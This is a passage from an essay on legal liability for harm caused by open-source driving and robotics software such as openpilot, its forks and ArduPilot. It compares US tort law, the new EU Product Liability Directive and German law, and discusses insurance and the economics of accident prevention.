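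*DeVries* applies only to maritime cases, so no court has to follow it after a car crash. New York adopted a similar rule on land in 2016, in another case against Crane. California, where comma.ai is based, still follows *O'Neil*. Even there, comma.ai couldn't escape liability just by showing that the car was running a fork. If the fault was in code the fork had copied unchanged from openpilot, comma.ai's own work would have contributed to the crash.

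### Is software a product?

Strict liability applies to products, which traditionally meant physical objects. Courts have long struggled to classify information that people use like a tool. In 1981, a federal appeals court treated aviation charts as products after a plane crash. Ten years later, the same court refused to treat a mushroom encyclopedia as a product after readers who relied on it became seriously ill. It compared a chart to a compass and the book to a set of ideas, and suggested in passing that software that fails to work as intended might also be a product.

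In more recent decisions, courts often look at exactly what went wrong. In 2022, a Florida court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a case about a distracted driver. In 2023, a federal judge in California examined social media apps feature by feature and allowed product liability claims over some features, such as weak parental controls.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) extended this approach to AI. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component part, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google helped integrate its language models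 into the service. This suggests that the supplier of a trained model can be liable under the same rule as the supplier of a physical part.

The ruling is weaker evidence than it may seem because it came before trial, when the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Later decisions have been mixed. In July 2025, a New York appeals court dismissed product claims against social media companies over a mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority thought the claims were really about content posted by users, for which federal law protects the companies.

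That objection is weak for driving software such as openpilot, because steering a car doesn't express an opinion. openpilot's source code on GitHub may be a form of speech, but a court could still treat the installed program as a product. In 1994, Louisiana's Supreme Court ruled in a tax case that software is physical property. That ruling might help victims there, since Louisiana's product liability law covers only physical things.

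### Does it matter that the code is free?

Whether the software is free matters a great deal for volunteers and probably little for comma.ai. Strict liability applies to people in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. The *Restatement* includes free samples and other products that companies give away as part of a commercial transaction. comma.ai gives openpilot away to people who buy a $799 device that needs it, so the software is clearly part of its business.

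ArduPilot's volunteers have a much better defence. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a formula that a charitable foundation developed to help judges decide whom to release before trial. After a released man killed someone, the victim's mother sued. The court held that the formula was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because nobody distributed it commercially.

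A company that contributes code to PX4 and sells drones that run it is a commercial seller of those drones, including the code in them. It is less clear whether the company is also a seller when a hobbyist downloads code that it contributed for free.

Negligence doesn't require a sale, so even people who work for nothing can be liable. An old but still useful test comes from the judge Learned Hand, who suggested in 1947 that someone is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

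cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose ArduPilot's developers know that the program accepts a dangerous combination of settings during flight. Adding a check would take $5,000 worth of their time, and without it there is a one in 500 chance of a $5 million injury. The expected harm is $10,000, so they should add the check. In practice, nobody knows the probability this precisely, and a court might hesitate to require unpaid work from volunteers.

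A victim would also have to find someone to sue. Hundreds of people may have worked on the code, and the person who wrote the faulty line may live abroad. The case would be strongest against a maintainer who knew about a serious fault and kept recommending the faulty version. Some courts might apply an older rule about gifts, under which a donor is liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the item was likely to be dangerous.

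### Fork authors and AB 316

Most fork authors sell nothing, so strict liability probably doesn't apply to them. That changes if an author sells devices with the fork already installed. It's unclear whether strict liability applies to authors who accept donations, especially if donors get early access to new features.

Fork authors face a more realistic risk of negligence liability than most volunteers do. Weakening driver monitoring is a deliberate choice, and an author can easily foresee what might happen. GitHub also records who made the change, which would make that easier to prove. But the victim would still have to show that the change caused the crash. The weaker monitoring would be irrelevant if the driver was watching the road and openpilot's original network failed to recognise a stopped car.

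The component-parts rule can help divide responsibility between comma.ai and the developer of an openpilot fork. If a court treats the fork as the finished product and openpilot as a component, comma.ai is liable for defects in its own code but normally not for how someone else combined that code with other parts.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This wording covers comma.ai, the author of a fork and the owner of the car.

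AB 316 has a modest effect because it leaves most other defences available. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another person was partly at fault. The victim still has to prove a defect or carelessness, which is often the difficult part with a neural network, and the law doesn't make that easier.

### The carmaker

A carmaker is normally liable only for defects that existed when the car left its control. In an influential 1980 case, a worker injured his hand in a moulding machine after his factory had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court ruled that the machine's manufacturer was not responsible for the altered design. Toyota could make the same argument about a RAV4 whose owner unplugged the lane-keeping camera and let openpilot steer.

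The defence has limits. In 1998, the same court considered the case of a 17-year-old worker injured by a meat grinder whose safety guard had been removed. It held that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the dangers of an alteration it can foresee. Carmakers must know by now that some owners install openpilot. But the owner has usually read at least some warnings from comma.ai, so another warning in the car's manual might not have changed what the owner did.

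A carmaker also remains responsible for its own systems, including factory cruise control that controls the speed while openpilot steers. If the cruise control failed to brake, the carmaker would probably try to show that the harness had interfered with it, and the victim would need an expert to prove otherwise.

A Florida appeals court recently upheld a $103 million award against Ford to a man whose Mustang had exploded, according to *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026). The tuning company Roush had added a supercharger, and experts never found the cause of the explosion. The jury could still infer a defect, because Florida law generally allows this when a product malfunctions in normal use and injures someone. The appeal was about that inference, not whether the modification protected Ford. A Ford dealership had also sold the car with the supercharger already installed, whereas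 openpilot's users alter their cars after buying them.

The inference could be more useful against comma.ai than against a carmaker. A victim may never find out why a neural network steered into the wrong lane, but if the car was in normal use and the official software was clearly in control, a jury might not need to know why.

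## Who is liable in the European Union?

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) makes a company that sells a device and supplies its open software strictly liable for defects in both, but it does not apply this liability to a private owner who installs the same software at home. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, so courts will use both directives until about the end of 2036.

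Two owners of identical comma devices could therefore have different rights, depending on when each device first reached the EU market. A software update that substantially modifies an old device also brings it under the new rules, because the law treats the device as a new product from the day of the update.

### What changes

The biggest change is that software is now clearly a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. US courts still decide this case by case. Information, including "the mere source code of software", is not a product. The text of openpilot on GitHub is therefore probably not a product, although the program installed in a car is.

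Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property (unless they use it only for work) and the loss of private data. Under the old rules, victims had to bear the first €500 of property damage, and a country could cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries. The new directive removes both limits.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. In the recitals, which explain the articles, the European Parliament and Council add that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. They also count some misuse as foreseeable, such as a machine operator's "lack of concentration". This weakens comma.ai's main defence, which would be that it tells drivers to stay alert and warns them about stationary vehicles. The company could still argue that nobody is entitled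 to expect a Level 2 system to stop for every obstacle.

### What counts as commercial?

Most of the cases below depend on whether somebody acted in the course of a commercial activity, a term that the directive doesn't define. Article 2(2) excludes open-source programs that somebody develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". The recitals give some guidance:

- Writing free software or contributing to it doesn't place it on the market. Neither does publishing it in an open repository, unless that is part of a commercial activity.
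- Supply by a non-profit organisation is normally not commercial.
- Supply for a price is commercial. So is supply in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

The law is much less clear when a company gives software away. Suppose a drone maker offers a free flight program on its website and collects no data. The program is exempt if only price and data matter, but not if the business context matters too, because the program helps to sell drones. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian entrepreneur who develops software, concludes from specialist articles that the context probably outweighs the zero price. This seems the better reading, since the directive's definition of market supply expressly includes products that a business gives away.

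A defendant might also rely on the word "or" in Article 2(2), which, read literally, exempts code that volunteers wrote in their spare time even if a company later sells it. The legislators can't have meant this, because recital 15 makes a manufacturer liable for free code that it builds into a product.

Even "software" has no definition, which the internet industry association eco criticises in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2025), a response to the German draft law. In its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill it sent to parliament in February, the German government replies, in effect, that the missing definition leaves room for new technology.

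### Six cases

The table shows who would probably be strictly liable if a defect injured someone:

| Who is sued? | Strictly liable? | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who publishes free code | No | Article 2(2), recitals 14 and 15 |
| Company that sells a device and supplies its own open code | Yes | Articles 4(5), 8(1) and 11(2) |
| Fork author who takes donations | Only if the donations make the fork commercial | Articles 2(2), 4(18) and 8(2) |
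| Owner who installs a fork for private use | No | Articles 4(9), 4(10) and 11(1)(a) |
| Garage that installs it for pay | Unclear | Articles 4(18) and 8(2), recital 39 |
| Maker of the modified car | Only for defects in its own car | Article 11(1)(c), recitals 18 and 36 |

Suppose a volunteer adds a faulty landing routine to ArduPilot and a drone injures a child. The volunteer isn't strictly liable. If a manufacturer built the routine into a camera drone and sold it, the manufacturer is strictly liable, but the volunteer still isn't. Similarly, a company such as Auterion, whose engineers write much of PX4, is strictly liable if it sells a product that contains the code, but not for contributing the code. The child's family could still sue the volunteer for negligence under national law, which the directive doesn't change.

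comma.ai is the manufacturer of the comma four, and it could hardly escape liability for openpilot by shipping the device without it. In a similar example in the recitals, a manufacturer that advertises a smart television with a video app is liable for defects in the app, even if the customer has to download it from another company's website. comma.ai advertises its device with hands-free driving, and the customer downloads openpilot from comma.ai itself.

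The open-source exemption probably doesn't help comma.ai either, because openpilot is part of its business. The company also trains its driving network on recordings that users' cars upload, and this use of personal data may count against the exemption because it goes beyond improving security or compatibility. comma.ai could reply that users can turn the uploads off, so they don't have to provide data in exchange for the software.

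A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It can't use this defence for software under its control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises a component, or if it can supply updates. If comma.ai sold a device in 2027 and released a faulty update in 2028, it would be liable for the update. It would also be liable for failing to release an update needed for safety, but not if it released the update and the owner didn't install it.

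comma.ai might also argue that nobody could have discovered a fault in its neural network. The directive accepts this defence only if the most advanced knowledge available anywhere was not enough to find the fault, and the relevant period lasts as long as the company controls the product. The argument would be hard to make after several similar crashes.

A driver's carelessness protects the manufacturer less in the EU than in Florida. In the Benavides case, Tesla's share of the compensation was only 33 percent. Under Article 13 of the directive, somebody else's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes a bystander. In the EU, Tesla would have owed the victims the full compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from the driver. However, European courts usually award much smaller sums, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.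 A driver injured after falling asleep could receive less or nothing, because the directive does take the injured person's own fault into account.

comma.ai is in California, so a victim might prefer to sue somebody in Europe. The directive makes the importer liable as well, or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists, the victim can sue a fulfilment company that, for example, stores and ships the devices. But an owner who orders a single device for private use is probably not an importer, since an importer has to supply the product commercially. There may then be nobody in Europe to sue except the owner or driver.

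The directive doesn't mention donations, so it doesn't settle whether a fork author who accepts them is acting commercially. Under the recitals of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, donations that exceed the cost of the software can be a sign of commercial activity, but accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not commercial. A court could borrow this test. If a fork costs its author €100 a month, donations of €80 look like help from other hobbyists, while donations of €3,000 in return for early access to new features look a lot like sales.

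If the fork is commercial, its author is strictly liable as the developer of a product. The author could try to limit this by calling the fork a modified version of openpilot. Someone who substantially modifies another manufacturer's product and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer, but isn't liable if the defect is in a part that the modification didn't affect. Under Article 4(18), if product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

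1. It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the hazard or increases the risk.

Weakening the driver monitoring clearly increases the risk. But if the crash happened because an unchanged perception network missed a stopped lorry, the author could blame comma.ai. Recital 36 lets a victim sue the maker of a component that is itself a product. The company might answer that the author only copied source code from GitHub, and that source code is not a product. That argument is weaker for a trained network, which consists of numbers that a computer runs rather than source code in the usual sense.

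comma.ai would probably not be liable for the author's own changes. Under recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a component merely by making its installation possible or by failing to forbid it.

### The private builder

The hardest case to interpret is an owner who installs a fork at home. Article 4(10) counts as a manufacturer anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use". An owner who builds a drone from parts clearly fits, and someone who makes an ordinary car steer itself might too.

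But the owner is not strictly liable. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it to somebody, and putting it into service means using it for the first time, in both cases "in the course of a commercial activity". Someone who flies a home-built drone for fun has done neither. The rule for substantial modifications has the same limit, so the owner of a modified car is not strictly liable either.

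Liability depends on what the machine is used for. If a photographer builds a drone and first uses it at a paid wedding, the photographer has put it into service and is strictly liable for its defects. A delivery firm that fits openpilot to its own vans could also be liable as a manufacturer if the change is substantial. A neighbour who uses the same drone or van only privately is not strictly liable. It is unclear whether the photographer would be strictly liable after flying the drone privately for a month before the first wedding.

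There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Strict liability puts the cost of accidents on businesses, which can include it in their prices, and a hobbyist can't do that. But a hobbyist's drone can injure someone just as badly as a commercial one.

The victim of a private builder has to rely on national law. German law works quite well for victims of car accidents. The keeper of a car, usually its owner, must pay for injuries it causes while in operation, even without being at fault, up to €5 million per accident. The driver is also liable unless they can prove that they weren't at fault. The German government explains that the manufacturer's liability is additional to theirs. The car's compulsory insurer can pay the victim first and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If a defect in openpilot caused the crash, the insurer could seek the money from comma.ai.

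German aviation law has a similar rule for drones. The keeper is liable to people on the ground without proof of fault, whether the drone is factory-made or home-built.

No such rule applies to robot arms. Suppose an owner trains an SO-101 arm to serve tea, and it spills boiling water over a visitor. The visitor must prove that the owner was careless, for example by not limiting how far the joints could move. If the owner took every precaution a reasonable amateur would take, the visitor may get nothing from the owner. In France the visitor would have a better chance, because people there are generally liable for harm caused by things in their custody, even if they did nothing wrong.

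In Germany, the keeper's liability has also generally not covered vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h, which would include many home-built delivery robots. *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (Hausding, 2026) reports that the government wanted to make the keepers of e-scooters liable and that parliament was due to vote on this in July 2026. A rule limited to scooters would not help someone injured by a robot.

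### Garages and carmakers

A garage acts commercially, so it can't use the private owner's defence. If it installs a comma four and a fork for €300, a victim could argue that it substantially modified the car and then supplied it for use on the road. If that argument succeeded, the garage would be liable as the manufacturer of the modified car, but not for parts that its work didn't affect, such as a tyre that was already defective.

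The garage has two good arguments against liability. First, it only returned a car the customer already owned, which may not count as supplying a product. Second, whether a change is substantial depends first on product safety law. The EU's general product safety regulation, to which recital 39 refers, doesn't treat a modification as substantial if consumers made it themselves or had it made on their behalf, for their own use. It is uncertain whether this test or a stricter one from vehicle law applies to cars.

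If the garage wins on either point, it can be liable only under ordinary national law, for instance for mounting the device carelessly. Recital 39 also protects businesses that carry out repairs or other work without substantially modifying the product.

Selling the device can expose a garage to more liability than installing it. A garage that orders comma fours from California and sells them to customers is an importer, and therefore as liable for a defective device as comma.ai. If it buys them from a European importer, it is a distributor. It would then normally be liable only if a victim asked who supplied the device or who else in the EU was responsible, and the garage failed to answer within a month.

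The carmaker has the easiest defence. If an owner connected openpilot to a Toyota, Toyota can argue that the defect did not exist when the car left its control. Modern carmakers can often update their cars after selling them, so for some purposes the cars never leave their control. But Toyota didn't supply or authorise openpilot, and leaving a connector behind the mirror doesn't amount to consent.

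A victim could instead argue that the original car was defective, because it accepted steering commands from a device that Toyota hadn't approved. Courts must consider how other products can foreseeably affect a car, and Toyota knows that openpilot exists. But the public probably doesn't expect a car to stay safe after its owner has unplugged the lane-keeping camera and connected something else. The claim would be much stronger if Toyota's own emergency braking failed when it should have worked.

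### What the victim has to prove

Proving that a neural network was defective would be very expensive for most victims. The directive helps them in two ways.

Under Article 9, a victim who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile its data into new documents. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. comma.ai could also ask an injured owner for evidence, such as the recording on the device.

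Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the victim would otherwise have to prove:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant doesn't disclose the evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctions in normal or foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
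| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for openpilot. The recitals name machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and the victim only has to show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the network works. A recording in which openpilot failed to slow down for a clearly visible lorry might be enough. comma.ai could still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the driver had pressed the accelerator.

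Companies worry that these rules go too far. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, wants courts to apply a strict plausibility test and to order disclosure only when the victim's need for the evidence outweighs the company's need for secrecy. The concern about trade secrets is fair, but a victim often can't give detailed reasons before seeing the evidence. The German government expects disclosure to cost businesses about €26,000 a year in total, based on 1,000 cases at 40 minutes each. Forty minutes may be enough to find a test certificate, but it is far too little to extract a crash recording and explain what a driving network did.

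The bigger weakness is that a company only has to disclose evidence it has. If comma.ai has banned a device from its servers, it may have no recording of the crash. The directive also doesn't require disclosure from anyone who isn't a party to the case, so a victim who sues only comma.ai can't use it to get data from Toyota, though national law may help.

### What contracts can still do

Article 15 of the directive forbids any contract that limits or excludes liability towards the injured person. Therefore, neither the MIT licence nor comma.ai's extra terms could defeat a claim under the directive, even from an owner who accepted them.

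If a stranger is injured, the ban in Article 15 may not stop comma.ai from using its indemnity clause to recover the compensation from the owner, because doing so doesn't limit the stranger's rights. The owner would have to rely on other rules, such as German law on unfair standard terms. If the owner is injured, the indemnity would cancel out the owner's compensation, so Article 15 should block it.

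Businesses have more freedom to divide liability among themselves. When several are liable, the victim can demand the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can try to recover a share from the others. Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer can agree by contract not to seek a share from a small software supplier. Together with any linked companies, the supplier must have fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets.

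For example, a drone maker could promise not to pass a €2 million claim on to its software supplier, a five-person firm. The supplier might not survive such a claim, and the drone maker is better able to insure against it. But the victim can still sue the supplier directly, so the promise protects the supplier only against claims from the drone maker.

### How far countries have got

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its new law on 8 October, and the law takes effect on the deadline. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that courts will still have to work out when a software fault justifies compensation.

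Austria is late. On 4 December, Januschewsky found that the justice ministry's draft had been through public consultation but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. It is unclear how many of the other 25 countries will meet the deadline.

A delay could hurt victims, because a directive generally doesn't create duties between private parties until a country has adopted it. An Austrian court would have to interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it couldn't ignore the wording of that law. If the wording prevented a claim, the victim might be able to bring a second lawsuit, against Austria, for adopting the directive late.

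## Who should carry the responsibility, and who pays when no one can?

The person who runs the machine should answer for carelessness, and the vendor should answer for defects and for the uses it advertises. Volunteers who give code away should answer for much less. But this division of blame doesn't help a victim if the responsible person has no money, so compulsory insurance matters at least as much. Most countries require it for cars, but only some require it for hobby drones, and robot arms at home generally need none.

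### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should mainly reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, summarizes the resulting rule as finding the "cheapest cost avoider" and making that person legally responsible.

Suppose ArduPilot's developers could block a dangerous combination of settings with $5,000 worth of work. If they don't, 10,000 builders must each spend two hours checking their settings, which costs $400,000 at $20 an hour. The developers are clearly the cheapest avoiders. For a crooked openpilot mount, the cheapest avoider is the owner, who can measure the mount in five minutes. Sending a technician to 30,000 cars at $100 a visit would cost $3 million.

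The rule is harder to apply when a crash needs two failures, such as a sleeping driver and software that misses a stopped lorry. Calabresi (2005), in *Neologisms Revisited*, lists three other ways to reduce the cost of accidents:

- prohibit the dangerous behaviour
- make people pay when they are at fault
- put the cost on the "best briber", the party best able to find the cheapest avoider and pay them to act

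comma.ai might be a good briber. It could give owners a discount for sending a photo of a straight mount, or pay fork authors to keep its safety tests.

Calabresi thinks each approach could work in theory, and that which one works best is an empirical question. A ban requires lawmakers to know the most, and the best-briber rule requires them to know the least. This is an argument for putting more of the cost on comma.ai, since no outsider knows how often its software fails or what would fix it.

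Posner mainly criticizes Calabresi for condemning fault-based liability without studying how it works. Later research suggests that this kind of liability reduces accidents, including car accidents, partly because careless people pay higher insurance premiums. Calabresi has since admitted that the book treated fault too "cavalierly", though he still doubts that it is often the best approach. Posner's evidence is a good reason to keep negligence liability for drivers, whatever the rule for companies.

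### The person who installs and runs the machine

comma.ai's terms put the risk on the user, and Tesla argued in the Benavides case that the driver alone caused the crash. The reasoning is that the owner chose to install the system, decides when to use it and can switch it off at any moment. The driver is also the last person who can prevent a crash. 汽车商业评论 counts the driver's final responsibility among the foundations of comma.ai's business, and thinks the federal investigation now threatens it.

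Developers of other autonomous systems seem to think similarly. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that the developers it studied left the main responsibility to the user, no matter how responsible they were themselves.

An operator can get the blame for a system they barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

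One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software misidentified the pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo whose factory emergency braking would probably have stopped it in time, but that braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Much of the press coverage still came to focus on the safety driver, who had been looking down. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Some openpilot installations also disable the car's factory emergency braking.

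Elish also explains that, under the rules for certifying aircraft autopilots, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly after monitoring for a long time. If the pilot then fails, the failure counts only as human error. comma.ai's rule that the driver must always be able to retake control could have the same effect.

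The comparison has limits. Uber's safety driver was doing an assigned job, whereas an openpilot owner chose the system and can unplug it. Elish's concept is also more about public blame than legal liability. And it doesn't fit every accident. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give several patients massive overdoses. The operators couldn't see the error, and the press blamed the computer rather than them.

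The fairest test seems to be what the operator could have noticed and done in time. A driver who goes to sleep at 80 mph is responsible for that decision, while an attentive driver with one second to correct a sudden swerve is much less responsible for what follows.

### The vendor who profits and advertises

The classic argument for making the vendor pay comes from Roger Traynor, a judge on California's Supreme Court. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, he wrote that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the expense among the public "as a cost of doing business". An injured person may be unable to do this. Another argument, based on fairness, is that a company that earns money from a risk and encourages people to take it should not leave strangers to bear the cost.

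Suppose comma.ai sold 10,000 devices a year and expected $6 million in claims. To cover them, it would have to add $600 to the price of a device that now sells for less than $1,000. Buyers would then pay for the danger to other people, and some might decide that the device wasn't worth it. The company could lower its price by making the system safer.

Vendor liability works less well if people can avoid the vendor. Because openpilot can run on other hardware, some owners might build their own devices if liability raised the vendor's price. Anyone harmed by those devices would then have a hobbyist to sue instead of a company, as victims of home-built drones usually do.

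The vendor may not be able to pay either. comma.ai has only a few dozen employees, and a judgment as large as the $129 million in compensation awarded in the Benavides case could bankrupt it. Vendors should therefore have to carry insurance too, because strict liability does little for victims if the vendor can't pay.

### The upstream project that knows the code best

An upstream project can correct a fault in thousands of machines with one update. In comma.ai's case, it also holds the training data that may explain the fault. An AI developer quoted in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) said that big companies with plenty of resources for research "must be held responsible" when what they create has unintended effects.

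Few of the developers in the study saw their own work this way. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, including employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. They then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

In one study, many participants acknowledged possible harms but thought dealing with them was somebody else's job. Programmers usually divide software into modules so that each person can work on one part without understanding the rest. This makes large projects manageable, but it also lets people treat the consequences of the whole system as outside their responsibility.

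Where responsibility went depended on the person's position:

- A developer of general tools compared the work to making equipment for producing pipes, which somebody else then turns into gun barrels.
- An engineer who built translation demos from existing components took no full responsibility for the framework underneath. He thought the "final responsibility lies at the client's side".
- A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence customers was glad that programme managers kept engineers away from the users.

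Widder and Nafus don't think these people were making excuses. One participant had no working time set aside for responsible AI, and nobody had asked him to consider it. Concern for reputation sometimes prompted companies to act, and one cancelled a contract after a customer's unethical use of its software became public. In another case, a team kept postponing a project to track garment workers' movements until the client gave up.

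The study can't show how common these attitudes are. The researchers found participants partly through their own contacts, and 26 of the 27 were men. The participants worked on AI in general, and the study doesn't cover people who install openpilot or build drones at home. Still, it suggests that appealing to developers' consciences will achieve little unless somebody gives developers the time and authority to act.

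Making the upstream project liable would give it a reason to provide both. But although ArduPilot's developers know the code best, they have never seen the frame, battery or wiring of a particular home-built drone. They also earn nothing from most of the drones that use their code, and may stop publishing it if they could lose their savings.

### Would liability drive volunteers away?

Organisations that support open-source software have made this argument most prominently. In April 2023, the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe, the Open Source Initiative and others warned in an open letter that the draft Cyber Resilience Act would have a "chilling effect" on open-source development. The Python Software Foundation, which runs the main public library of Python code, also objected that the draft could make it responsible for products that others built with code it gave away.

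The draft already exempted non-commercial software, but the exemption was narrow and vague. The foundations feared that a project might count as commercial because it accepted donations or because companies paid some of its contributors. EU lawmakers responded by clarifying the exemption and creating a category with lighter obligations, the open-source steward. In the separate negotiations on product liability, the European Commission proposed another exemption to avoid hampering innovation or research. The final directive includes it as a binding article.

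The foundations were right that the first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act was unclear, but their claim about what volunteers would do was an untested prediction, and they had an interest in the outcome. Their main concern was paperwork and fines under a cybersecurity law, so the episode is weak evidence of how volunteers would react to liability for injuries. There doesn't seem to be a good study of that.

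The indirect evidence is mixed. American production of small aircraft fell from almost 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed product liability. Congress then barred most claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and production recovered somewhat. But recessions, fuel prices and a large supply of used aircraft also hurt sales, and evidence from companies may not apply to volunteers.

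comma.ai reacted to legal pressure in the opposite way. After NHTSA threatened it with fines in 2016, it cancelled a commercial product and published the code. If free code carries less liability than a product, liability rules can encourage people to publish code.

Volunteers can already be liable for negligence in many countries, but this hasn't stopped thousands of people from contributing to ArduPilot and PX4. Lawsuits against volunteers are so rare that most contributors probably never think about the risk, though one large judgment against a hobbyist could quickly change that.

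A reasonable compromise would make unpaid developers liable only for gross negligence, which is close to the German rule on gifts. It would protect people who make honest mistakes, but not a company that publishes free code to sell its devices.

### Shared responsibility

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", with the user keeping the main responsibility. But the user may not know about a risk, because suppliers keep information secret or don't know about the risk themselves, or because it arises only when the parts work together. The proposal is about users whom regulators already supervise. The case for sharing responsibility is stronger for a home builder, who usually knows less and can't demand documents from suppliers.

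If a driver falls asleep while using a fork with weakened driver monitoring, and the unchanged openpilot network misses a parked police car, the driver and the fork author have both contributed a great deal to the crash. comma.ai knows the most about the network but has no control over the fork's monitoring. The four criteria help identify who should pay something, but not how much. Working that out could take years and require several expert witnesses.

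Sharing responsibility can also make it easier for everyone to avoid blame. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each party can plausibly blame another, and poor records make it hard to find out who was right. The victim shouldn't have to wait for that to be settled, so an insurer could pay first and then recover the money from the driver, the fork author and comma.ai.

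### The builder who can't pay

Liability is supposed to make people careful, but it is much less effective when they can't afford to pay for the harm they might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a mathematical model to work out what happens when people are "judgment proof", meaning that they can't fully pay what a court orders.

Suppose a $10,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $5 million accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It reduces the expected harm by:

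(2% − 1%) × $5 million = $50,000

The builder should therefore take the precaution. But a builder with $200,000 can't lose more than that, so under strict liability the precaution reduces the builder's own expected payments by only:

(2% − 1%) × $200,000 = $2,000

A builder who considers only the money will skip the precaution.

Negligence liability gives a somewhat stronger incentive, because a builder who takes proper care owes nothing at all. The precaution then saves the whole expected payment:

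2% × $200,000 = $4,000

This is still less than $10,000. Under negligence, the precaution starts to pay for itself when the builder has $500,000, compared with $1 million under strict liability. Shavell also concludes that, in general, negligence leads people to take proper care at a lower level of wealth. This is a good argument for the EU's choice not to hold private builders strictly liable, although that choice leaves some victims without compensation.

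Real builders also want to avoid hurting people and may fear prison, so they are probably more careful than the model predicts. Shavell mentions criminal penalties as one way to influence people with few assets.

Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem, because few builders in this position would buy it. At a fair price, full cover for the accident costs $100,000 without the precaution (2 percent of $5 million) and $50,000 with it. An uninsured builder expects to pay only $4,000. About 96 percent of the premium would cover losses that the builder could never pay.

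If the law requires insurance, the builder has a financial reason to be careful only when the insurer can verify the precaution. In that case, the builder spends $10,000 to save $50,000 in premiums. Otherwise, the premium is the same with or without the precaution. Insurers can easily check whether a drone has a parachute, but it is much harder to check whether somebody tuned it properly or watches the road.

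The 2 percent risk keeps the arithmetic simple, but the risk for most hobby machines is far lower. At a risk of one in 100,000 a year, fair cover for the same accident would cost $50 a year plus the insurer's expenses, which most hobbyists could afford.

Requiring builders to own enough to pay for an accident would be much worse than requiring them to buy insurance. A person with $200,000 could afford a $50 insurance premium but would fail a $5 million wealth test. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that both requirements can exclude people with few assets from activities they should be able to pursue.

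### Which insurance would pay?

| Machine | Compulsory cover for injuring others | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Car, EU | At least €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per victim | Few for injured people |
| Car, US | Required in almost every state, but often very little | Serious injuries can cost far more |
| Drone of 20 kg or more, EU | About $1 million | Damage above that amount |
| Hobby drone under 20 kg, EU | Depends on the country; Germany requires cover | Uninsured pilots elsewhere |
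| Hobby drone, US | No federal requirement | Household policies differ |
| Robot arm at home | Generally none | No cover unless the owner bought some |

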